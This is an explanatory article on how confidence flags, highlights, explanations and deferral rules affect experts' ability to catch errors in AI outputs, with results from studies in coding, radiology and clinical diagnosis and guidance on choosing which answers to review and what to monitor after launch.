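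Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and the software flags 60 of them. Without seeing the flags, experts catch 30 of those 60 and 20 of the other 40. When they see the flags, they catch 42 of the 60 but only 12 of the other 40. The flags raise their sensitivity from 50% to 70% on the flagged answers, but only from 50% to 54% on all the wrong answers.

Recording how long experts spend and which sources they open also helps, because they may start checking less carefully before they miss any more errors. A third group could see the same number of flags placed at random, which would show how much of the effect comes from being warned at all. None of the experiments below had such a group.

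### Highlights on generated code

Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited 30 employees of a large US technology company. Half had more than five years' experience with Python, and four had less than one year. Each person had ten minutes to correct each of three short pieces of code and could run a set of tests at any time. Codex, an OpenAI model, had written the code in 2022. The errors were Codex's own, but the researchers had picked tasks on which it made some.

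The first piece of code was supposed to recognise numbers with no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5, but it was full of keywords that don't exist in Python. The second converted a number to base 7 but added an extra 0 to every result. The third looked for the most common word in a text and had two small mistakes.

Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on low-probability tokens, and one with highlights on tokens that other programmers had tended to change. The researchers set the probability threshold at 0.694 so that both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of text (205 and 203 characters).

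| Average result | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Rated usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens brought no measurable benefit. Programmers took slightly longer with these highlights than with none, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.51). They were clearly faster with highlights on edited tokens than with highlights on low-probability ones (*p* = 0.003). Highlights on edited tokens also saved 40 seconds compared with no highlights, but this difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.066). The number of tests passed did not differ significantly between conditions. The ten-minute limit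 probably hid part of any real difference in speed, because most people reached it in two of the three conditions.

The better highlights came from nine other programmers who had already corrected the same code, six on each task, with tests to confirm their corrections. The researchers highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. In the base 7 task, this highlighted only the extra 0, and deleting it was enough to pass every test. These highlights were close to an answer key, which nobody has for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to predict edits from large logs of programmers' past changes, but they did not test one.

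The programmers acted on highlights of frequently edited tokens but mostly ignored highlights of low-probability tokens. They left 53.5% of the frequently edited tokens unchanged without highlights and 35.3% with them. For the low-probability tokens, the figures were 76.8% and 73.9%. One participant recalled a highlight every two or three lines and dismissed them all as noise. In the base 7 task, the low-probability highlights marked correct words such as `class`, `if` and `return`, so the programmers lost little by ignoring them.

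There is no clear sign that programmers neglected the unhighlighted code. With edited-token highlights, they left 87.1% of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged. The published averages imply they would have left about 87% of those same tokens unchanged without highlights, though this estimate is rough because the three tasks were not spread evenly across the conditions.

The highlight may have led some programmers to relax. Code with the extra 0 deleted passed all the tests but failed in a special case they did not cover. Three of the nine programmers who saw the highlight on the 0 submitted this faulty version, compared with two of the 11 who saw no highlights. Those three also submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average instead of 7.5. The groups were too small for either difference to be conclusive.

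Some programmers were unsure what to do even when the highlights were accurate, because a highlight doesn't show whether to delete the token, replace it or add something beside it. They asked for explanations. They also preferred shading to exact probabilities, and most disliked a single score for the whole piece of code because it didn't help them locate the error.

### Colour-coded warnings on diagnostic advice

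Physicians benefited from warnings in one trial, though it is hard to say which part of the warning helped. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained clinically important errors, planted deliberately. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, participants had to be doctors registered in Pakistan with at least ten hours' training in using language models.

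One group of doctors saw only the advice. The other also saw two warnings: a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical questions and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. For comparison, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points in the team's first trial, which used a different model and different groups.

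Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the three ratings to set the colour. The researchers had planted the errors, so the models were judging faulty recommendations that weren't their own, and the trial doesn't test a signal of a model's confidence in its own answers.

The colour was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it reached that level but stayed below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95, 90 and 70 (average 85) would give red, and ratings of 100, 100 and 97 (average 99) would give orange. Models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so a faulty recommendation could average 95 and get the same orange as a sound one.

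Neither the abstract nor the registry entry gives the colours of the six recommendations. If all three recommendations with planted errors were red and none of the sound ones were, the colours nearly revealed which were wrong, and a weaker signal would help less. If the colours matched the errors poorly, the benefit must have come from the reminder or from generally greater caution. The researchers planned to compare the effect across colours, which would help to settle this.

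The same doctors saw both the reminder and the colours, so the study can't separate the effects of the two warnings. That would have required two more groups, one with only the reminder and one with only the colours. The distinction matters in practice. A reminder takes almost no effort to display, but it is the same for every case and can't show which recommendations are faulty. The colours require ratings from three models for every piece of advice.

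The score also combines several skills. According to the copy of the registry entry on Syfrah (2026), a doctor earns 18 points for the most accurate final diagnosis or nine for a reasonable one. Plausible alternatives, the findings for and against each, and the next steps earn up to one point apiece. The abstract reports only one overall difference, with sound and faulty advice combined. If the whole benefit came from the three faulty cases, it was about 15 points per case. If the warnings also raised scores on the sound cases, doctors were reasoning more carefully in general, not just catching errors.

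Half of the advice in the trial was wrong. Where errors are rare, most red lights would be false alarms even if the ratings worked equally well, and doctors who learned this might start ignoring them.

### Radiologists who gave AI predictions too little weight

Experts can also fail to benefit from a machine's good estimates by discounting them, which means giving a signal less weight than its measured accuracy warrants. The programmers who ignored the low-probability highlights were not discounting, because those highlights had shown no value.

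In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied discounting by having 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI, an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, gave a probability for each possible disease. The answer key combined the assessments of five chest radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience.

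The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. The radiologists did move their own estimates towards the AI's predictions. Diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident.

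Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The effect of both mistakes is easier to see with odds:

new odds = old odds × *L*^*w*.

Here *L* is the factor by which the AI's prediction changes the odds of disease, and *w* is the weight the radiologist gives the prediction. The radiologist uses the prediction in full when *w* is 1 and discounts it when *w* is lower.

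Suppose a radiologist has noticed a shadow on the lung and puts the odds of pneumonia at 1 to 1, or 50%. On its own, the AI's prediction would multiply the odds by 4. But that prediction is based largely on the same shadow, so it justifies multiplying the radiologist's odds by only 1.5.

| How the radiologist uses the prediction | New odds | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only what is new (*L* = 1.5, *w* = 1) | 1.5 | 60% |
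| Treats it as independent (*L* = 4, *w* = 1) | 4 | 80% |
| Treats it as independent but gives it half weight (*L* = 4, *w* = 0.5) | 2 | 67% |

In this invented case, discounting the AI's prediction partly makes up for counting the shadow twice. If the AI had relied on something the radiologist hadn't seen, 80% would have been right, and giving the prediction half weight would have made the estimate too low. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues show that a radiologist who only discounted the AI would still do better with it than without it. Accurate predictions can make diagnoses worse because radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

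A doctor who learned the same outdated guideline as the model may mistakenly treat the model's confidence as independent support for that guideline.

In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggests two remedies. One is to train people to combine probabilities better, which he calls hard. The other is to train AI systems to focus on information that the human isn't already using, even if this makes the systems less accurate on their own.

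### When an expert is right to disagree

An expert who has information the software lacks should give the software's output less weight than its accuracy alone would suggest. In the radiology experiment, the clinical history improved diagnoses. It included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used.

The same applies to a flag on a written answer. A pharmacist who knows that a child's kidneys are injured is right to reject the usual dose of meropenem even if no flag appears. A flag may also appear because the question left out the child's weight and the model gave a different dose each time. A pharmacist who knows the weight can check the dose and accept it despite the flag.

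Counting how often experts overrule a machine doesn't show whether they are wrong to do so. Researchers have to compare the experts' final decisions with the best decisions possible from the same information. In one part of their experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the AI's predictions, at least two weeks apart. This let them estimate how much each prediction should have changed the radiologist's assessment.

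For some combinations of their own reading and the AI's prediction, the radiologists did worse on average after seeing the prediction. Private knowledge alone can't explain this, because someone who combines information correctly should not, on average, do worse after receiving more of it.

Untrained people also discount confidence signals, though apparently for a different reason. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked untrained online participants to judge whether statements were true. GPT-4o gave a probability that each statement was true, and the researchers made sure these probabilities were calibrated. When GPT-4o was confident, participants were right less often than if they had followed it.

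The laypeople gave GPT-4o's estimates about the right weight but trusted their own impressions too much. At least 7.7% of their wrong classifications came from errors in combining the two. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight. Evidence of the software's accuracy might help them, while people who overrate their own judgment may need to see how often they are wrong. The two experiments used different tasks and software, so they don't show whether experts discount AI more than laypeople do.

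A coarse display need not be much worse than an exact figure, since participants did almost as well with one of only three possible probabilities as with the exact one. The researchers call the three-level display a stoplight, but they used no actual colours in this test because they didn't want the presentation to affect the results.

### Less effort when the software seems sure

A person who sees a confident prediction, or no warning, may stop looking. In the experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, fact-checkers put in less effort when GPT-4o gave a confident estimate. This made their own judgments only slightly less precise, and overall they still did better with its estimates than without them.

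In Dell'Acqua's model (*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 2022), people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI improves, so a very good AI can lead to worse joint results than a mediocre one. He tested this on 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 résumés, some of them with an algorithm's recommendations.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins doubts that the experiment's differences in accuracy would replicate. He points out that the intervention was weak and the *p*-value only just below 0.05. The researchers also described the good and the bad AI in different words, so the recruiters may have reacted to the wording and not to the software's quality. He is more confident about the results for time and effort.

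Recruiters can be professionals at their task, unlike the online fact-checkers, but neither experiment had experts look for errors in a language model's answers. To test how flags affect that search, researchers would have to include confident errors, which a confidence signal leaves unflagged, and count how many of those errors experts catch with and without the flags.

### Marks on single words and readers without medical training

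Warnings can also make people more trusting. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could open the model's links or search the web. All lived in the United States, had at least an undergraduate degree and had used language models before. They were not experts, because the researchers excluded anyone with a medical occupation.

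Each person saw the answer alone or with one of three marks: a stated confidence for the whole answer, a stated confidence for each step of the argument, or red shading on words with low token probability. Unlike the ratings in the physicians' trial, all three marks were confidence signals from the answering model.

People who saw shaded words agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no marks. Marked steps and a single score did not change agreement significantly. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was about 66% without marks, 65% with shaded words or marked steps, and 62% with a single score.

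The effect of the shading is easier to follow if rejecting the model's answer counts as a flag by the participant.

| Display | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 48% | 17% |
| Shaded words | 43% | 11% |

People accepted more of the correct answers and more of the wrong ones, and the two effects cancelled out. They may have done so because a few red words made the rest of the answer look safe, although the study didn't test this. Some participants said the shading showed them where to check.

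People who saw marks on the steps of the argument searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people without marks, and opened fewer of the linked sources. They also became less confident in their own answers. They seem to have used the marks in place of outside checking, even though the same model produced both the confidence figures and the answer.

These results are consistent with the finding that radiologists discount the model's answers. Unlike radiologists, who have their own opinion, people with no medical knowledge have little to weigh against the model's answer. A hospital that tests a display on members of the public could therefore misjudge how its doctors will react.

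### Explanations beside a wrong diagnosis

Programmers asked for reasons along with their highlights, so an obvious idea is to show experts how the model reached its answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and three groups saw advice from GPT-4 in different formats, none with a confidence signal. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice.

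The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. Where there is a range, the two figures are for cases with a correct explanation and cases with an incorrect one.

| Format of the advice | Matched a correct diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 75–88% | 63–80% |
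| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists with the list of five diagnoses gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4's first choice far more often than the others did. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. The evidence is limited. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven cases with the list, five with the single diagnosis and four with the step-by-step reasoning, and these were not all the same cases. Some radiologists may also have reached the same wrong diagnosis without help.

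Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI and 7.2 points above the group that saw a single diagnosis. Part of this advantage may come from GPT-4's accuracy, which was 80% when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the three formats were all right or all wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. They note that this also removed cases in which the advice could make the most difference.

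Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and 69% to 75% when they saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation. The reasoning mainly made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

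## Choosing which answers an expert should check

An organisation can use a confidence signal to warn an expert about doubtful answers, or to decide which answers the expert reads at all. Reading fewer answers saves time but misses more errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many errors the unread answers contain, how much a review costs and how much harm a missed error does.

### Four arrangements

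In this hypothetical example, a model gives 1,000 answers and 80 are wrong. The signal flags 200 answers, 48 of them wrong. The expert catches 70% of the errors in the answers they read. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the expert never rejects a correct answer.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert checks everything | 1,000 | 56 | 24 |
| Expert checks only flagged answers | 200 | 34 | 46 |
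| Signal decides alone and withholds flagged answers | 0 | 48 | 32 |
| Expert checks everything and looks again at flagged answers | 1,166 | 56 to 66 | 14 to 24 |

Automatically withholding every flagged answer stops 14 more errors than having an expert review the flagged answers, but it also withholds 152 correct answers that the expert would release.

The second look covers the 166 flagged answers that passed the first reading, 14 of which are wrong. It catches about ten of the 14 if it is as good as the first reading and independent of it, but none if the expert overlooks the same things again. A different expert is therefore a better choice for the second look.

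An expert has to review about six flagged answers to find one error, compared with about 36 unflagged ones. A second expert who independently reviews the flagged answers finds one more error about every 17 reviews. A team with time for a few hundred reviews may therefore find more errors by having a second expert read the flagged answers than by having one expert start on the unflagged ones, provided the second expert catches at least a third of the errors the first one missed.

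These figures assume that the expert is equally likely to catch flagged and unflagged errors. Flagged errors may be easier to catch, for example if the model invented a reference that the expert can look up. They may be harder if they concern obscure facts that the expert doesn't know. The next table keeps the expert's overall sensitivity at 70% and varies only the sensitivities for flagged and unflagged errors.

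| | Equally hard | Flagged errors easier | Flagged errors harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on flagged errors | 70% | 85% | 55% |
| Sensitivity on unflagged errors | 70% | 47.5% | 92.5% |
| Errors caught by checking only flagged answers | 34 | 41 | 26 |
| Errors caught by checking everything | 56 | 56 | 56 |

If flagged errors are harder for the expert to catch, an expert who skips the unflagged answers will miss more than half of the errors they could have caught. Flags can also change how carefully an expert reads, as the previous section described, so in the fourth arrangement the expert should finish the first reading before seeing the flags.

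### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being wrong, the expert's sensitivity is *s*, a missed error costs *L* and a review costs *c*. On average, a review prevents a loss of *p* × *s* × *L*. It is worth doing if this is more than it costs:

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*, so *p* > *c* / (*s* × *L*).

With a review cost of 10, a sensitivity of 0.7 and a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 10 / 700, or about 1.4%. In the example, 24% of the flagged answers and 4% of the unflagged ones are wrong, so the expert should check both groups. If the loss from a missed error were only 200, the threshold would be 7.1% and the expert should check only the flagged answers. Most answers in high-stakes work have more than a 1.4% chance of being wrong. Even in the Finnish patient records, where the model did well, about 4% of answers were wrong.

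Experts also reject some correct answers. If they do so at a rate *f* and each such mistake costs *K*, the threshold becomes

*p* > (*c* + *f* × *K*) / (*s* × *L* + *f* × *K*).

With *f* = 0.1 and *K* = 20, it rises only from 1.4% to 1.7%.

The rule needs a real probability, and a signal's raw score often isn't one. A team can get one by having experts label a sample of answers and calculating the share that is wrong in each range of scores. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives results that allow such a calculation. The model got 89 of 1,218 test prompts wrong (7.3%). The least confident fifth of its answers contained 64 of the errors, and the most confident 427 contained none.

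When a sample of *n* answers contains no errors, the upper end of the 95% interval for the error rate is about 3/*n*. For 427 answers this is 0.7%, below the threshold of 1.4%, so an expert could skip answers like these. The estimate is slightly optimistic because the cut-off comes from the same results.

If experts can't read every answer that qualifies, they should start with those with the highest *p* × *s* × *L* / *c*. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ranking on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them with planted errors. Its formula replaces *s* with a rating of how easily a reviewer could correct each type of error. When only 144 answers could be reviewed, ranking by risk alone selected about 43 errors that could be corrected from the source material, while ranking by the full formula selected about 102.

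The fuller ranking put wrong numbers first and left unread every answer that overstated a finding's scope. More harm, measured by severity, remained than when the researchers ranked by risk alone. They also set the ratings themselves and tested no human reviewers. A team that uses such a ranking should still have experts read some of the errors that are hard to correct.

### A system that learns when to defer

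Passing a doubtful answer to another checker helps only if that checker does better on it. In the test with 1,218 prompts, passing the least confident 10% to a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, raised accuracy from 92.7% to 93.4%. Sending it half of the answers lowered accuracy to 87.7%, because the larger model was less accurate on this task.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built CoDoC, a system that uses past cases to learn when a clinician is likely to do better than an image classifier. They describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, a version of which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs the classifier's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome, for example from a biopsy. It doesn't need the image or access to the classifier's internals.

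For each range of scores, CoDoC estimates what would change if a clinician decided instead. Suppose that 2% of women with cancer and 5% of women without it have scores just above the point where the classifier reports cancer. Suppose also that clinicians would miss 30% of these cancers and correctly clear 80% of the healthy women. Deferring to clinicians would then lower overall sensitivity by 0.6 percentage points (2% × 30%) and the false-alarm rate by 4 points (5% × 80%). If sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are weighted equally, CoDoC defers these cases because the reduction in false alarms is larger than the loss of sensitivity.

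The very high scores might include 30% of the cancers and only 0.1% of the healthy women. Deferring to the same clinicians for these scores would lower sensitivity by 9 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by less than 0.1 points, so CoDoC relies on the classifier. The hospital chooses how much weight to give missed cancers and false alarms. Cancers are rare, so estimates for a narrow range of scores are unreliable, and CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made a difference only when there were few past cases to learn from.

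The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two people normally read each image and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 64.9% | 6.1% |
| Standard double reading | 67.6% | 3.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 4.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 3.1% |

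The setting that reduced false alarms also lowered the number of human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. False alarms fell by 25% according to the abstract, but by about 20% when calculated from the rounded rates in the table.

In tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial classifiers. It could not improve on the two best, even when the researchers let it learn from the test cases. Both were much better than the radiologists, and their scores didn't identify cases on which radiologists had an advantage. Before a team pays experts to review doubtful answers, it can use its own past cases to check whether the AI's scores identify those on which experts do better.

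Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work "purely theoretical" in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023) because it used only historic data. The results depend on the assumption that clinicians read a deferred case as they would without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians, nearly all of whom practised hospital medicine. They chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once.

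On the conditions the classifier tended to get wrong, the clinicians' treatment decisions were 62% accurate without AI and 50% accurate when they saw its predictions. Accuracy partly recovered when a message that the model "defers to you" replaced these predictions. But the clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they did without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they were instructed not to. A hospital therefore has to measure its experts' performance on deferred cases separately.

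### What changes with written answers

In screening, clinicians had already read the past images and their opinions were already recorded. A team that wants the same kind of rule for a language model has to pay experts to check a sample of answers and record which errors they catch. It also needs an answer key, which may be easier to dispute than a biopsy result.

A screening decision is a yes or no, so a clinician's verdict can replace the classifier's. A written answer may contain several claims, and an expert who finds an error also has to correct it. Where possible, the software should score each claim separately, so that an expert can check one doubtful dose without reviewing the whole page.

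Scores from classifiers and language models also mean different things. A classifier's score near 0 or 1 means it is confident, so CoDoC mostly sends the expert cases with scores in the middle. A language model's answers go to the expert when their scores are low. CoDoC's method could show how common confident errors are among the high-scoring answers, but could not identify them.

### Tests with language models

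Several tests from 2025 and 2026 used confidence signals to choose which of a language model's answers to review. Reviewing a random half of the answers would catch about half of the errors, so a signal has to beat that to be useful.

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, had a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, question simulated patients, order tests and make diagnoses. They also tried a new signal. After each consultation, they hid the diagnosis and reasoning and asked the same model whether the evidence it had collected was enough for a diagnosis. The signal was a score based on the probabilities the model gave to five levels, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient".

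Two other tests used different models and tasks. *Pinocchio* (2026) scored answers to financial questions. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) compared the stated or raw confidence of models, including Anthropic's Opus, with a more cautious combination of signals. The last column of the next table shows the gain over random review in percentage points.

| Test and signal | Answers sent for review | Errors among them | Gain |
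|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, token probability | 50% | about 68% | 18 |
| Qiu and colleagues, sufficiency of evidence | 50% | 97% | 47 |
| *Pinocchio* | 50% | 83% | 33 |
| *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Opus's raw confidence | 49% | 69% | 19 |
| *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Opus with combined signals | 79% | 87% | 8 |

The combined signals caught more of Opus's errors mainly by sending more answers for review.

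Confident errors are much harder to select for review. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which also covers financial questions, reviewing the 20% of answers selected using signals from the models' output caught only 7% to 25% of the confident errors. Reviewing a random 20% would catch about 20% of them, and reviewing the 20% selected using probes caught 26% to 40%.

In the study by Qiu and colleagues, the new signal worked well on seven common acute conditions, where 98.9% of the accepted diagnoses were right. Repeating each consultation five times and accepting the most consistent diagnoses gave the same figure but took five times as much computation. On cases from many specialties, only 55% of the accepted diagnoses were right. Using a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for the consultations raised this to 86%, which is still far too low.

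The researchers therefore proposed a test before launch. The software accepts half of a set of local cases, and the hospital calculates a 95% lower bound for the share of accepted answers that are right. If the bound is below 95%, the hospital tries repeated consultations, and if those also fail the test, clinicians review everything. With 150 accepted cases, this rule allows at most three errors.

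In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), letting a Qwen model ask for missing evidence hardly changed the share of clinical cases it decided wrongly. When the model could only decide or defer, it handled 68.5% of cases itself and got nearly a quarter of those wrong, or 16% of all cases. When it could also ask for evidence, it handled 54% of cases itself, and its wrong decisions made up 15% of all cases.

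Researchers who publish savings in expert time usually assume that the reviewers make no mistakes. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), clinicians reviewed a model's judgments about when patients' cancer treatment had moved to a new stage. Reducing errors to 5% required reviewing 82% of patients if they were chosen at random, 62% if they were chosen by the model's stated confidence and 45% if they were chosen by the paper's new method.

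The study treated the clinicians' verdicts as correct. Its result for random review implies that about 28% of the model's judgments were initially wrong. If reviewers caught only 70% of errors, about 8% of the judgments would still be wrong after they had checked every one, so no method of choosing which judgments to check could lower the error rate to 5%.

### What to monitor after launch

| What to measure | What it shows |
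|---|---|
| Errors in a random sample of unflagged answers | How many errors the signal misses |
| Share of answers flagged, and share of flags that are right | Whether the experts' workload or the value of a flag has changed |
| Results on a fixed set of questions after each model update | Whether the model or the signal has become worse |
| Time per review for each expert | What a review costs, and whether experts have begun to skim |
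| Share of known errors that experts catch when a few are mixed into their work | The experts' current sensitivity |

Checking the sample of unflagged answers matters most, because errors in answers that nobody reads may stay hidden. The experts shouldn't know which answers come from this sample. If they find six errors in 200 answers, the observed error rate is 3%. Assuming they catch 70% of errors, the true rate is about 4%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 9%. Under the 1.4% threshold, a team could stop checking unflagged answers only after experts had checked about 300 in a row without finding an error.

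Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, warn that hospitals may not know when a vendor changes a model. They recommend tracking how often people edit, accept or escalate the model's output. They also recommend combining results from similar tasks, because a fault that is rare in each task may be obvious across all of them. If a model judge does the routine monitoring, people need to check its verdicts regularly.

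If the share of flagged answers falls from 20% to 10% after an update, the model may have improved, or it may be making more confident errors. Experts can find out which by checking the sample of unflagged answers. After any update, the team should also reset the threshold using newly labelled answers. A change in the cases can matter as much as a change in the model. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tests, on liver cancer, the share of accepted diagnoses that were right fell from 98.9% to 88.3% when the researchers added more cases of a rarer type.

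An expert whose review time halves may have become more efficient or may be skimming, and the share of known errors they catch helps to show which. Averages can hide differences between individuals. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed clinicians who received colour-coded alerts from a model judge about their own notes. The clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes even before an alert appeared, but those who most often left red alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end. The researchers suspect that these clinicians had stopped engaging with the system.
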